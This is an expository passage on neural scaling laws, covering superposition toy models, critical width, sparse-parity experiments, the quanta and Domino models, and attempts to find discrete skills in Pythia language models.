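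p(m²/2 + 1) + p(m²/2 + 2) + … ∝ (m²/2)^(-(a−1)) ∝ m^(-2(a−1))

This is the weak-superposition sum with a cutoff at m²/2 instead of m, which doubles the exponent. In the trained networks, the measured exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(a−1). These two values are equal at a = 1.5, so the loss should fall as 1/m when feature frequencies are near Zipf's law, and faster when they are skewed enough that a exceeds 1.5.

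The derivation doesn't fully explain this rule. If the loss were the sum of a 1/m term and an m^(-2(a−1)) term, the slower decline would dominate in wide networks, and the exponent would be the smaller of 1 and 2(a−1). Liu and colleagues suggest that when frequencies are very skewed, training gives the most frequent features extra room, so their errors fall faster than 1/m. They describe the rule as an observation and cannot predict exactly where the switch happens. They also trained networks wide enough for m²/2 to exceed the number of features, so that none should have been squeezed. For a above 1.5, the exponent still rose above 1, though not as far as 2(a−1), so the limit on well-separated directions cannot be the only reason it rises.

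The strong case also lacks a scaling law for data or training time, which the skills theory provides. Liu and colleagues expect such a law to depend on how the angles between features change during training, but leave this to future work.

### The critical width

Liu and colleagues controlled the degree of superposition with an optimiser term that either shrank the direction vectors or pushed them towards length 1. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network without that term to see which features it would represent when trained only to minimise the loss.

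In their main experiment, 10,000 features were equally frequent and 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with lengths near zero, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width increased, the fraction of features represented rose gradually to 100% and the second group disappeared. Physicists call this kind of gradual change a continuous phase transition. With only two or three features, Elhage and colleagues had seen abrupt switches between dropping a feature, letting it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

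Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from representing it. Dropping a feature adds its average squared value to the loss, about (4/3) · E/n at any width. A represented feature picks up crosstalk, the sum of the false signals from the other active features. They treat the crosstalk as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution and use the Welch bound for its variance, which is roughly (4/3) · E/m when every feature is represented.

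The bias has to keep this noise from producing outputs for thousands of inactive features, so it must be several times larger than the typical noise. The best value is about √(2 log(n/E)) times the noise's standard deviation, or 3.3 times in the main experiment (log is the natural logarithm). But the bias also lowers the outputs of active features. The network can partly compensate by lengthening the directions, but no single length is right for both weak and strong activations. When every feature is represented, the remaining error per feature is approximately

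(2/3) · (E²/(n·m)) · log(n/E)

Dropping a feature also spares all the others its noise, and Guo and colleagues take this into account when they look for the number of represented features that minimises the total loss. In the limit where active features are many but still a tiny fraction of the total, full representation becomes optimal at a critical width of

m* ≈ E · log(n/E)

The constant in front depends on the distribution of strengths, and is 1 when they are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The formula gives 265 for the main experiment. The trained networks had reached full representation by a width of 350, and a fuller numerical version of the theory closely matched their transition.

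The simplified formula also gives the shape of the loss curve:

| Width relative to m* | Share of features represented | Loss relative to dropping every feature | Exponent at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 25% | 1 |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 1 |

Real networks follow the table only roughly because it assumes extreme sparsity, but the experiments showed the same pattern. Loss fell slowly with width below the critical width m* and at a rate close to 1/m above it. A researcher who measured only networks somewhat narrower than m* could fit an exponent of 1/3 and miss the 1/m law.

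Guo and colleagues also varied E. The critical widths for different values of E matched when divided by E · log(n/E). Below the transition, the loss grew in proportion to E. Above it, the loss grew roughly as E², because each additional active feature both receives crosstalk and adds to it. Liu and colleagues had earlier found the loss roughly proportional to E, but in small networks with few active features and unequal feature frequencies.

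When Guo and colleagues forced all directions to have the same length, training brought the mean squared overlap down to the Welch bound in every case they tested, which supports the theory's assumption about overlaps. Above the transition, the predicted loss was slightly too high, because trained networks arrange their directions so that large positive false signals are rarer than they would be under a bell curve. This discrepancy shrinks as the number of features grows relative to the width.

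Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. For sparse, independent features, an arrangement without overlap is never optimal, because the network can always add another feature by pointing it in the opposite direction to an existing one. This lowers the loss in proportion to the new feature's frequency and raises it only when both features are active at once, which is far rarer. The ideal weak case, with exactly m features at right angles, therefore needs something besides the loss to maintain it, such as a penalty on the lengths of the vectors.

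*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves a related threshold for a simpler task, in which features are either on or off and the readout only has to identify which are on. If the directions are evenly spread and the overlaps small, the same kind of ReLU readout succeeds with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is well below m/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination of active features holds only up to about √m active features. In one of the paper's examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions and every overlap has a size of 1/7. The theorem guarantees a correct readout for any three active features, but the readout also correctly identifies all six active features in the input shown. The theorems cover what a given set of directions can do, and Guo and colleagues add that training stops representing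 all of the features at about the width where such a readout would begin to fail.

### How general the 1/m law is

The loss generically falls as 1/m only if the network is wider than the critical width, which depends mainly on how many features are active at once. The total number of features matters much less, because it enters only through a logarithm. A width of 4,096 is critical when about 1,060 of 50,000 equally frequent features are active at once, or about 400 of ten million. With fewer active features, a model of that width would be in the range where the loss falls as 1/m.

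Unequal feature frequencies raise the critical width. Guo and colleagues let the frequencies follow a power law and found that networks represented the most frequent features first. Rare features were worth including only at larger widths, so the critical width increased with a. At a given width, however, the loss was lower than with equal frequencies, because frequent features took up more of the dimensions and had less crosstalk. The simple theory doesn't predict this lower loss because it treats all represented features alike. A more detailed calculation gets the direction of the effect right but overestimates how strongly individual features respond.

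Correlations between features also affect the loss. When the number of active features varied more from one input to the next, with the average held fixed, the critical width increased, and so did the loss at widths above it. Guo and colleagues tested only correlations that treat all features alike, whereas in language some features occur together and others exclude each other.

The transition blurs when frequencies are very skewed, and it stayed well defined only for a up to about 1. At a = 2, the lengths of the directions declined continuously with rank even in narrow networks, with no clear line between represented and dropped features. Word frequencies have an a close to 1, and the skills theory requires a above 1. In that range, the toy model has no derived critical width, and the only basis for predicting the exponent is the rule that Liu and colleagues observed.

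## Experiments on small networks whose structure is known

Both theories depend on quantities that nobody can measure directly in a language model, such as how often it needs each skill or how many features it has to represent. Researchers have therefore designed artificial tasks in which they set these quantities, trained small networks on those tasks and compared the results with the theories' predictions.

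### Five hundred small tasks

Michaud and colleagues designed a task called multitask sparse parity to satisfy the hypotheses of the quanta model. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Only one of them is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks applies. The other 100 are task bits with random values. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the correct answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Training provides only inputs and answers, so the network has to learn which three bits determine the answer for each subtask.

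A network that has identified only two of a subtask's three bits still predicts the parity no better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. The loss on each subtask is therefore 1 bit until the network can use all three, and zero once it has learned the subtask. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with a = 1.4, so the most common subtask makes up about 35% of inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000.

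Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped quickly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order from the most to the least frequent subtask, and the mean loss fell smoothly. Larger networks and larger training sets both lowered the mean loss by increasing the number of subtasks solved. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random initial weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

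The exponents matched the theory less well. The theory assumes that learning time is proportional to 1/p(k), so a subtask that is 100 times rarer should take 100 times as long to learn. In the experiment, learning time was proportional to p(k)^(-0.81), so the rarer subtask would take only about 42 times as long. The mean loss fell as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45, while the theory predicted 0.29.

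The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of this gap. With a = 1.4, a learning time proportional to p(k)^(-0.81) grows as k^1.13. After S steps the network has learned n ∝ S^(1/1.13) subtasks, and since the loss falls as n^(-0.4), the step exponent is 0.4/1.13, or about 0.35. The rest of the gap may be due to the number of subtasks. The theory assumes infinitely many, but there are only 500 here, so the remaining loss falls faster. When a network has learned ten subtasks, the loss from the other 490 falls with a local exponent of about 0.51 in n instead of 0.40, which raises the step exponent from 0.35 to 0.45.

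The parameter and data exponents also differed from the predictions. The parameter exponent was below the predicted a − 1 for small a and above it for large a. The data exponent was too high for small a. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to stopping each run when the mean test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the subtasks. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the total grew roughly as D^(1/a), as predicted.

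### A version with an exact solution

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with a model simple enough to solve on paper. The correct answer to every subtask is built into the model, which only has to raise the strength of each answer from nearly 0 to 1. Each strength is the product of two trainable numbers, in imitation of a network with two layers. The larger one number is, the faster the other grows, so the strength rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off:

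strength of skill k at time t = 1 / (1 + (1/s − 1) · e^(−2·η·p(k)·t))

Here s is the starting strength and η is the learning rate. Time and frequency appear only as the product p(k) · t, so a skill that is half as common takes exactly twice as long to learn. The solution gives the same exponents for steps, data and parameters as the quanta model, and it also gives the coefficients. For compute, defined as parameters times steps and split optimally between them, the exponent is (a − 1)/(a + 1), or about 0.17 at a = 1.4.

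A real network also has to discover the subtasks. To measure what this requires, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single subtask. It learned 22 times more slowly than the model and needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. With these three constants fixed, the model predicted fairly well when a network would learn each of five subtasks as training time, data or width increased. In a transformer, the time at which each of five subtasks began to emerge also grew as k^a.

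The model predicted when networks start to learn a skill better than it predicted how learning continues. Networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, because several neurons contribute to it and learn at different speeds. With too few examples of a rare skill, networks learned less of it than predicted, perhaps because they treated those examples as noise. Small networks also occasionally used their neurons for a rare skill and missed a more common one, so networks tend to learn skills in order of frequency but do not always do so. In this model, each input involves only one skill, so skills cannot interact.

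### Skills that compete for the same parameters

Nam and colleagues measured learning times in their two-layer network with plain gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient (how much a small change in that parameter affects the loss). Michaud and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the gradients so that parameters with small gradients also change substantially. Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Physics of Skill Learning* that learning time should be proportional to 1/p(k) only with plain gradient descent.

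In the first experiment, a network learned two parity tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. With the Adam optimizer, the rarer task took far less than ten times as long to learn, and performance on it started to improve rapidly only when the network had finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

To explain this, they built the Geometry model, in which each skill is a direction in parameter space and the network's level of skill is how far it has moved in that direction. They trained the model with a simplified variant of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. While the common skill is unlearned, its gradient is much larger and determines nearly all the signs, so the rare skill makes little progress. Once the common skill is learned, its gradient vanishes and the rare skill determines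 the signs. The rare skill therefore took at most about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was. Under plain gradient descent, the two gradients simply add, and the rare skill's learning time grew roughly as 1/p, while Adam's results fell between these two cases.

In the Domino model, the limiting case, each skill is so much rarer than the one before it that the network learns them strictly one at a time, and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps S, and the loss falls as S^(-(a−1)). The step exponent therefore equals the parameter exponent, whereas in the quanta model it is always smaller.

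For the multitask parity experiment with a = 1.4, the accounts compare as follows:

| | Time to learn the k-th subtask | Step exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta model | k^1.4 | 0.29 |
| Measured learning times, with an endless list | k^1.13 | 0.35 |
| Domino model | k | 0.40 |
| Measured loss curve | k^1.13 | 0.45 |

The measured learning times lie between the two models' predictions, as expected for Adam. Ziming Liu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with several Adam settings and found that the exponents varied with them. With the best-performing settings, the step and parameter exponents both tended to lie between (a − 1)/a and a − 1. The step exponent therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the data, so it is a poor way to infer skill frequencies.

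The same issue affects language models. Ziming Liu and colleagues note that the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla data gives exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.37 for data. In the quanta model, the data exponent must be smaller than the parameter exponent, and nearly equal exponents fit the Domino model better. But they don't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. It also assumes that each skill is far rarer than the last, which fits poorly with a power law, where neighbouring skills have nearly equal frequencies.

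If competition for parameters causes the Domino effect, separating the skills should remove it. Ziming Liu and colleagues trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99% of the examples. Ordinary networks learned to square that number only after they had learned to square the other. Networks with a separate part for each number didn't learn them in sequence, and they learned faster overall. This design requires knowing in advance how to divide the task into skills, and nobody knows how to do that for language.

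In another experiment, Ziming Liu and colleagues gave the Geometry model 1,000 skills but fewer dimensions, so the skill directions had to overlap. With the sign-based optimiser and a = 1, the loss fell as a power of the number of dimensions, with an exponent of about 0.34, whereas the quanta and Domino models would both give 0. This exponent equals the Chinchilla parameter exponent, but the match is suggestive at most, because the exponent changes with a and the "parameters" of this model are abstract directions. The experiment does show that overlap can change the exponent even when the loss is still a sum over separate skills.

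### Skills that build on one another

In multitask sparse parity, learning one subtask doesn't help a network learn the others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed this in *On the creation of narrow AI* by letting several control bits be 1 at once. If two are on and each subtask has three task bits, the answer is the parity of all six. With 100 task bits, there are about 160,000 ways to choose three and 1.2 billion ways to choose six, so finding the right six by trial and error would be hard. But a network that has already learned the two three-bit parities only has to combine their answers. Broad training can therefore teach a network the simpler skills it needs to learn a narrow skill that would be hard to learn alone.

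Ziming Liu and colleagues tested directly whether prerequisites help. They trained a network on two parities of two bits each and on the parity of all four bits, with the three tasks equally frequent. The network began to learn the four-bit task just after it had mastered the other two. When they replaced the four-bit task with the parity of four unrelated bits, which is just as hard by itself, the network took much longer to learn it. Frequency cannot explain the difference, so the network must have reused some of what it had learned.

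*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines frequency and prerequisites in one rule. The time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by the skill's frequency. Learning one skill can therefore make another easier and move it earlier in the learning order.

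The first experiment tested the case without prerequisites, using 64 separate parity tasks. More frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The drop in mean loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop for a typical single task.

They then built 32 tasks that each combined two parities, one private to the task and one shared by all of them. The combining rule was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned neither parity can still predict 1 with probability 3/4, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. A network that has learned only the private parity can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0. When it is 1, both answers are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. On the task they highlight, the loss paused at about 0.5 bits, then dropped to nearly zero when the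 network learned the shared parity. This illustrates how the loss on a token that depends on several quanta would fall in steps. With enough steps, the curve would look smooth.

The order of learning also depended on the training data. In a version where one task builds on another, the network usually learned the simpler task first when the two were almost equally frequent. When the dependent task was five times as frequent, the network mostly learned that task first, apparently directly, without building on the simpler one. A fixed list of quanta learned in a common order is therefore too simple a description even of this small task, because the mix of training data can determine whether the same skills form a hierarchy or a flat list.

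None of this prevents a power law. Minniti and colleagues argue that deeper skills in a hierarchy are more numerous but rarer, and that the loss follows a power law if number and rarity grow in the right proportion. In tests with three different frequency exponents, the fitted parameter exponents were within 6% of the predictions. The data exponents differed from the predictions by 10% to 27%, although the fit covered only the middle part of each curve and depended on where that part began and ended. Minniti and colleagues assumed that every skill needs the same number of parameters. If the k-th skill instead needed a number proportional to k^d, the parameter exponent would be (a − 1)/(1 + d).

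Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a task with a more natural structure, turning digits into English number names. They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers and grouped its predictions by when they improved during training, which gave 13 candidate quanta. Three developed almost entirely at the start of training. Most of the others developed between about 250 and 1,500 steps, and rarer ones tended to come later. A simplified model built from the candidates agreed with the transformer's top choice on 84.7% of predictions. This agreement is encouraging, but the method looks for on-off units, so finding some is weak evidence that the transformer learned in discrete steps.

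### Progress before the jump

A network may acquire a skill gradually, with the sudden drop in loss appearing only at the end. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022) studied single parity tasks. According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a measure of how closely the network's weights resembled the solution rose continuously in that study, even while performance was still flat.

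Naidu and colleagues looked for more specific signs of progress. They trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks, such as binary addition, multiplication and finding a path through a graph. Six showed a clear transition, in which the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute budgets and then fell rapidly. The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's hidden vectors, to test whether networks represented the intermediate results a standard algorithm would need. For addition, one such result is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column.

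Some of these results were present well before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call them quiet features. To check whether networks use them, they removed individual features from the hidden vectors:

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before removal | Loss after removal | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 7.5 × 10^(-10) | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10^(-10) |
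| 32-bit addition | Carry | 1.5 × 10^(-10) | 0.030 | 1.6 × 10^(-10) |
| 16-bit addition | Next input bit | 7.5 × 10^(-10) | 7.5 × 10^(-10) | 8.5 × 10^(-10) |
| 32-bit addition | Next input bit | 1.5 × 10^(-10) | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10^(-5) |

A network that has mastered addition relies heavily on the carry. The next input bit, which the network needs for the following digit, mattered for 32-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones, so a probe can sometimes read a feature that the network doesn't use. After the transition, many quiet features once again became harder to read, perhaps because larger training budgets led to a different representation.

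These findings are a problem for the claim that a quantum is either fully learned or absent. One could keep the claim by treating the carry as a separate quantum, but then learning a quantum would not always reduce the loss, and the loss would no longer be a simple sum over missing skills. Alternatively, learning may be gradual and only its effect on the loss abrupt.

The solvable model supports the gradual reading. A skill that starts at a strength of one millionth spends about 73% of its learning time reaching a strength of 10%, and the other 27% going from there to 90%. Its strength grows by a steady percentage from the start but is at first too small to notice, so nothing special happens at the apparent jump. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped learning. Zou and colleagues showed that the power law holds whether skills are learned gradually or suddenly.

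### Changing the strength of superposition

Experiments on superposition explanations vary how much features overlap. Yizhou Liu and colleagues did this in their toy model by varying weight decay, the optimiser term that shrinks the direction vectors or, at negative settings, pushes them towards length 1. This let them compare weak and strong superposition with the same data and width.

They trained networks with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, using ten settings of weight decay and 17 values of the frequency exponent a between 0 and 2. The results fell into three regimes. With weak superposition, the loss fell slowly with width and closely matched the total frequency of the dropped features. In the cases closest to the ideal of m features at right angles, the width exponent was about a − 1. With strong superposition and moderately skewed frequencies, the width exponent stayed near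 1 regardless of a. With strong superposition and very skewed frequencies, the exponent rose with a.

The two strong regimes follow the empirical rule from the previous section, by which the exponent is about the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1). The rule implies large differences between weak and strong superposition:

| Frequency exponent a | Width exponent, weak | Loss after doubling the width, weak | Width exponent, strong | Loss after doubling the width, strong |
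|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 87% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 25% |

Larger networks, with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, gave a stricter test because the feature frequencies did not always follow a power law. With strong superposition, the width exponent was 1.01 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 for a power law with a = 1.2, and 0.89 for a linear decline. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did. Strong superposition also gave lower losses at the same width.

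Yizhou Liu and colleagues also checked the geometry. In the strong regime, the number of features with directions longer than 1 was close to m²/2, and the mean squared overlap between those directions was close to the Welch bound. The remaining features had larger overlaps, some of which hardly shrank with width. At large a, overlaps varied more than they would between random directions, apparently because frequent features took up more room. Dividing features into well-separated and squeezed ones is therefore only approximate when frequencies are very skewed, which is also when the exponent departs from 1.

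Some of the fitted exponents may be unreliable. The smaller networks covered only a tenfold range of widths, and the researchers fitted a power law every time, even where the theory predicts none. With weak superposition and a below 1, the loss falls so slowly that almost any curve looks straight over that range. Very strong weight decay causes another problem because it removes even features that the network has room for, so the loss depends on the weight decay as well as the width.

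The negative setting also forces strong superposition on the network, so it is useful for comparing regimes but cannot show which regime would arise without it. Guo and colleagues' experiments without the extra term are better evidence on that point. Weight decay may not affect language models in the same way, since they have many layers and a different loss.

### Superposition and the speed of learning

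These experiments measured the loss at the end of training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how superposition affects the loss during training. They trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", a fixed rule that produces the correct answers. The k-th of the 1,024 input features has a frequency proportional to k^(-a), and the teacher multiplies that feature by k^(-b), so a larger b makes rare features matter less.

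In the version without superposition, the student has a separate dimension for each feature. It learns common features first, and Chen and colleagues derive that the loss falls with training time at an exponent of

(a + 2b − 1)/a

When b is 0 this is (a − 1)/a, the step exponent of the quanta model. The measured exponents matched the formula closely.

In the version with superposition, fixed random directions compress the 1,024 features into 512 dimensions or fewer. The student learns a transformation of the compressed vector, and the same directions map the result back to 1,024 outputs, followed by a bias and a ReLU. The exponent in the middle part of training was now close to 1 for every reported combination of a, b and width.

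The difference is greatest when the frequencies have a long tail. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is about 0.09 without superposition, so ten times as much training lowers the loss by 19%, compared with the 90% it would with an exponent of 1. A tenfold increase in the exponent doesn't mean that the student reaches a given loss ten times sooner. The advantage is also temporary, because the compressed student's loss eventually reaches a floor set by its width, while the uncompressed student can keep improving.

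Chen and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the mixing of features. Without superposition, the student learns rare features later than common ones. In one snapshot it had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features and had barely started on the others. With superposition, each dimension carries a mixture of common and rare features, so a change that helps one also affects many others, and the errors on all features decline together. A simplified calculation without the ReLU shows why random mixing would even out the learning speeds. It does not produce the exponent of 1, which appeared only with the ReLU and bias and which no one has yet derived.

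The student without superposition also lacks a ReLU and a bias, so the experiment does not isolate how much of the speed comes from overlap alone. The random directions were fixed, and learning them might have changed the result. When Chen and colleagues made them trainable, however, the result changed little, with exponents of 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 at three widths and only slightly lower loss.

The compressed student's final loss fell with width as a power law with exponent 1.30. Chen and colleagues regard this as consistent with the earlier work on superposition, but it is clearly steeper than the 1/m law. Their model was more like language models in its use of compute. The best width grew roughly as compute to the power 0.27. The number of trainable parameters, which is the square of the width, therefore grew as compute to the power 0.54, close to the equal growth of parameters and data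 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

The learning speed is much harder to reconcile with language models, because the Chinchilla data exponent is far below 1 in both the original fit and the refit. If language models are in strong superposition, something else must slow their training, perhaps the feature-processing layers that this student lacks.

### What artificial tasks can establish

Networks trained on multitask sparse parity learn rare skills later than common ones, whereas in Chen and colleagues' compressed student, common and rare features improve together. In both cases, the input frequencies followed a power law and the loss fell roughly as a power law, so we can't tell from the shape of a loss curve which process produced it.

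Such experiments can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a scaling law. Networks that learn separate skills in rough order of frequency produce smooth scaling curves, and overlapping features produce a loss close to 1/m under a wide range of frequencies. But these results depend on structure that the experimenters supplied. They chose the frequencies, used parity because a partial solution does no better than guessing, and made the toy model's features independent. The results cannot show that text consists of skills with power-law frequencies, or that imprecise representation is what limits a language model.

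## Looking for discrete skills in real language models

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of the skills needed to predict it, so tests of the quanta model on real language models rely on indirect signs. The most direct of these is the loss on individual tokens. If a model acquires skills one at a time, its loss on the tokens that need a skill should fall when it acquires that skill.

### The loss on ten million tokens

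Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of test text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. The exponent of 0.083 describes how the mean loss fell with size across the six smallest models. The researchers left out the largest model, which didn't fit the curve.

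Losses close to zero were by far the most common on individual tokens, and larger models had more of them. But these tokens contributed little to the mean loss. Most of it came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between one in 32 and one in a thousand.

In the simplest version of the quanta model, a token has a high loss before the network learns the relevant skill and a low loss afterwards. The distribution of losses would then have two peaks, and tokens would move from the high-loss peak to the low-loss peak as models grew. The Pythia losses did not fall into two groups. This is only weak evidence against discrete skills, because two peaks would be hard to see in text either way. Even a perfect predictor would have different losses on different tokens, and a rare word probably has a higher loss than a common one before the network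 learns to predict it.

The loss also fell more slowly during training than predicted. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a step exponent of 0.077, but the training curves had exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. In networks trained on sparse parity, the loss had fallen faster than predicted. The correction that Zou and colleagues proposed, in which common patterns get a head start, would lower the predicted step exponent to 0.038, near the bottom of the measured range.

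The loss curves for individual tokens varied widely. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size and hardly changed otherwise, but on most it fell at several sizes. There were only seven models, each about 2.6 times larger than the previous one on average, so an "abrupt" drop here means one that happened between two neighbouring models.

### Tokens that need several skills

Smooth learning would produce gradual improvement, but Michaud and colleagues argue that discrete skills can too, because most tokens depend on several quanta. To continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the capital of", a model benefits from knowing that a name comes next, that the name is a country's, and that the country is France. If models acquire these pieces at different sizes, the loss on that token falls in several small steps. Tokens whose loss falls in one sharp drop would be the extreme case, where the prediction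 depends on a single skill.

This reply may well be correct, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. With enough skills per token, the quanta model can fit almost any declining curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between single-skill and multi-skill tokens presupposes the hypothesis, and that larger networks might learn something entirely different instead of adding to a list of skills. Michaud has since worried that the reply may be an epicycle, like the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to make their theory fit observations.

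Clean single-skill tokens exist in artificial data, but they were the exception in the Pythia models. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that in another synthetic task, the loss on each token dropped to zero within a short window, at a different time for each token, as in sparse parity.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly, by grouping tokens that a network predicts in the same way. They used the gradient of the loss on a single token, which has one entry for each parameter. If a network uses the same internal machinery for two tokens, the same parameters should matter for both, and the two gradients should point in similar directions. The method has four steps:

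1. Run the smallest Pythia model on test text and select 10,000 tokens that it predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means a probability above 90%. Exclude tokens that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the same text, because the model can get these by copying.
2. Compute the gradient for each token, using only the parameters inside the network's layers, and rescale it to length 1.
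3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients, which gives a table of similarities with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns.
4. Apply spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups of similar items, to divide the tokens into 400 clusters.

One of the clusters contained tokens that continue different numerical sequences, always by adding one. Another contained line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which the model can predict only by tracking the length of the current line. In most clusters the next token was always the same, though usually for a coherent reason. The method also found clusters in a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. One contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained nouns that the model had to pick out from earlier in the story.

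Many but not all of the clusters made sense to a human reader. This is good evidence that even a very small model handles different kinds of prediction in different ways. But the clusters are not evidence that the model's knowledge comes in discrete units, because Michaud and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the method assigns every token to exactly one. Assigning tokens this way assumes that every token depends on a single skill, which they consider unrealistic. They selected tokens with very low loss partly because they expected more of these to depend on one skill.

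### Do the cluster sizes match the exponent?

If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, the sizes of the clusters should follow the frequencies of the quanta. A log-log plot of cluster size against rank should then be a straight line with slope −a. The parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08.

The measured slope depends on the number of clusters chosen, so Michaud and colleagues drew the curves for many different numbers of clusters and measured the slope of their common outer edge between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope was −1.24. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

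The measurement is also compatible with very different predictions, because an error of 0.2 either way allows values of a from 1.04 to 1.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about 33 million times as many parameters if a is 1.04, but only about five times as many if a is 1.44. The range also includes 1.34, the value that follows from the Chinchilla parameter exponent, so the measurement can't be used to decide whether the theory should match the decline of the whole loss or only of the part above the floor.

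Another reason for doubt is that the method gave the wrong slope on data where the true slope was known. When Michaud and colleagues applied it to a network trained on sparse parity, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, it returned about −1.1. If it had the same bias on Pythia, the true slope there would be about −1.5, far from the predicted −1.08.

The choice of tokens is also a problem, because the clusters can include only skills that the smallest model has already mastered, while the scaling law depends on the skills it still lacks. Even with a precise measurement, we would have to assume that the frequencies continue in the same way further down the list. The agreement between −1.24 and −1.08 is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

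### Splitting the loss on a single token

The claim that most tokens depend on several skills would be easier to test if one could separate the contributions of those skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this by dividing up the movement of the parameters during training. Between two checkpoints (saved copies of the network), the loss on a token changes by approximately

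sum over directions of (slope of the loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

The directions are at right angles to each other in parameter space, and the researchers add a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction. For each direction, the researchers then cluster the tokens whose curves have similar shapes. A token can belong to different clusters for different directions, so the method doesn't assume that each token depends on a single skill.

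The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The ordinary loss curves differed between digit positions, so clustering them separated, for example, the thousands digit from the others. But it did not isolate carrying. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one, close to the share expected by chance. When the clustering used the curves for separate directions, the best cluster was 97% carries. About 36% of these clusters had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss flattened, compared with none of the clusters based on the ordinary loss.

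Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and a third contained similar-looking phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. Along one direction, when the loss on one of these last two clusters fell, the loss on the other rose.

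This is the best support so far for the idea that smooth token curves contain several abrupt changes. But a jump along one direction may not show up in the model's prediction, because a simultaneous change along another direction may cancel it. The method also searches the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, which may make it more likely to find abrupt changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues add that a single direction could mix many concepts. They have tested only small models, because the method needs very frequent checkpoints.

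Minniti and colleagues also allowed several quanta per prediction when they analysed their transformer for number names. At each checkpoint, they calculated how much a training update based on all the examples would lower the loss on each prediction. They then approximated the resulting table as a sum of quanta, each consisting of a fixed set of predictions and a curve showing when those predictions improved.

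The simplified model built from 13 such quanta had 36% as many parameters as the transformer. It had 39 small components, and on average about six were active per prediction. For 23 of them, a rule based on one or two properties, such as the preceding word, predicted fairly well when the component would be active. Components related to zeros inside a number, as in 3002, responded only weakly, and the transformer made its worst errors on such numbers.

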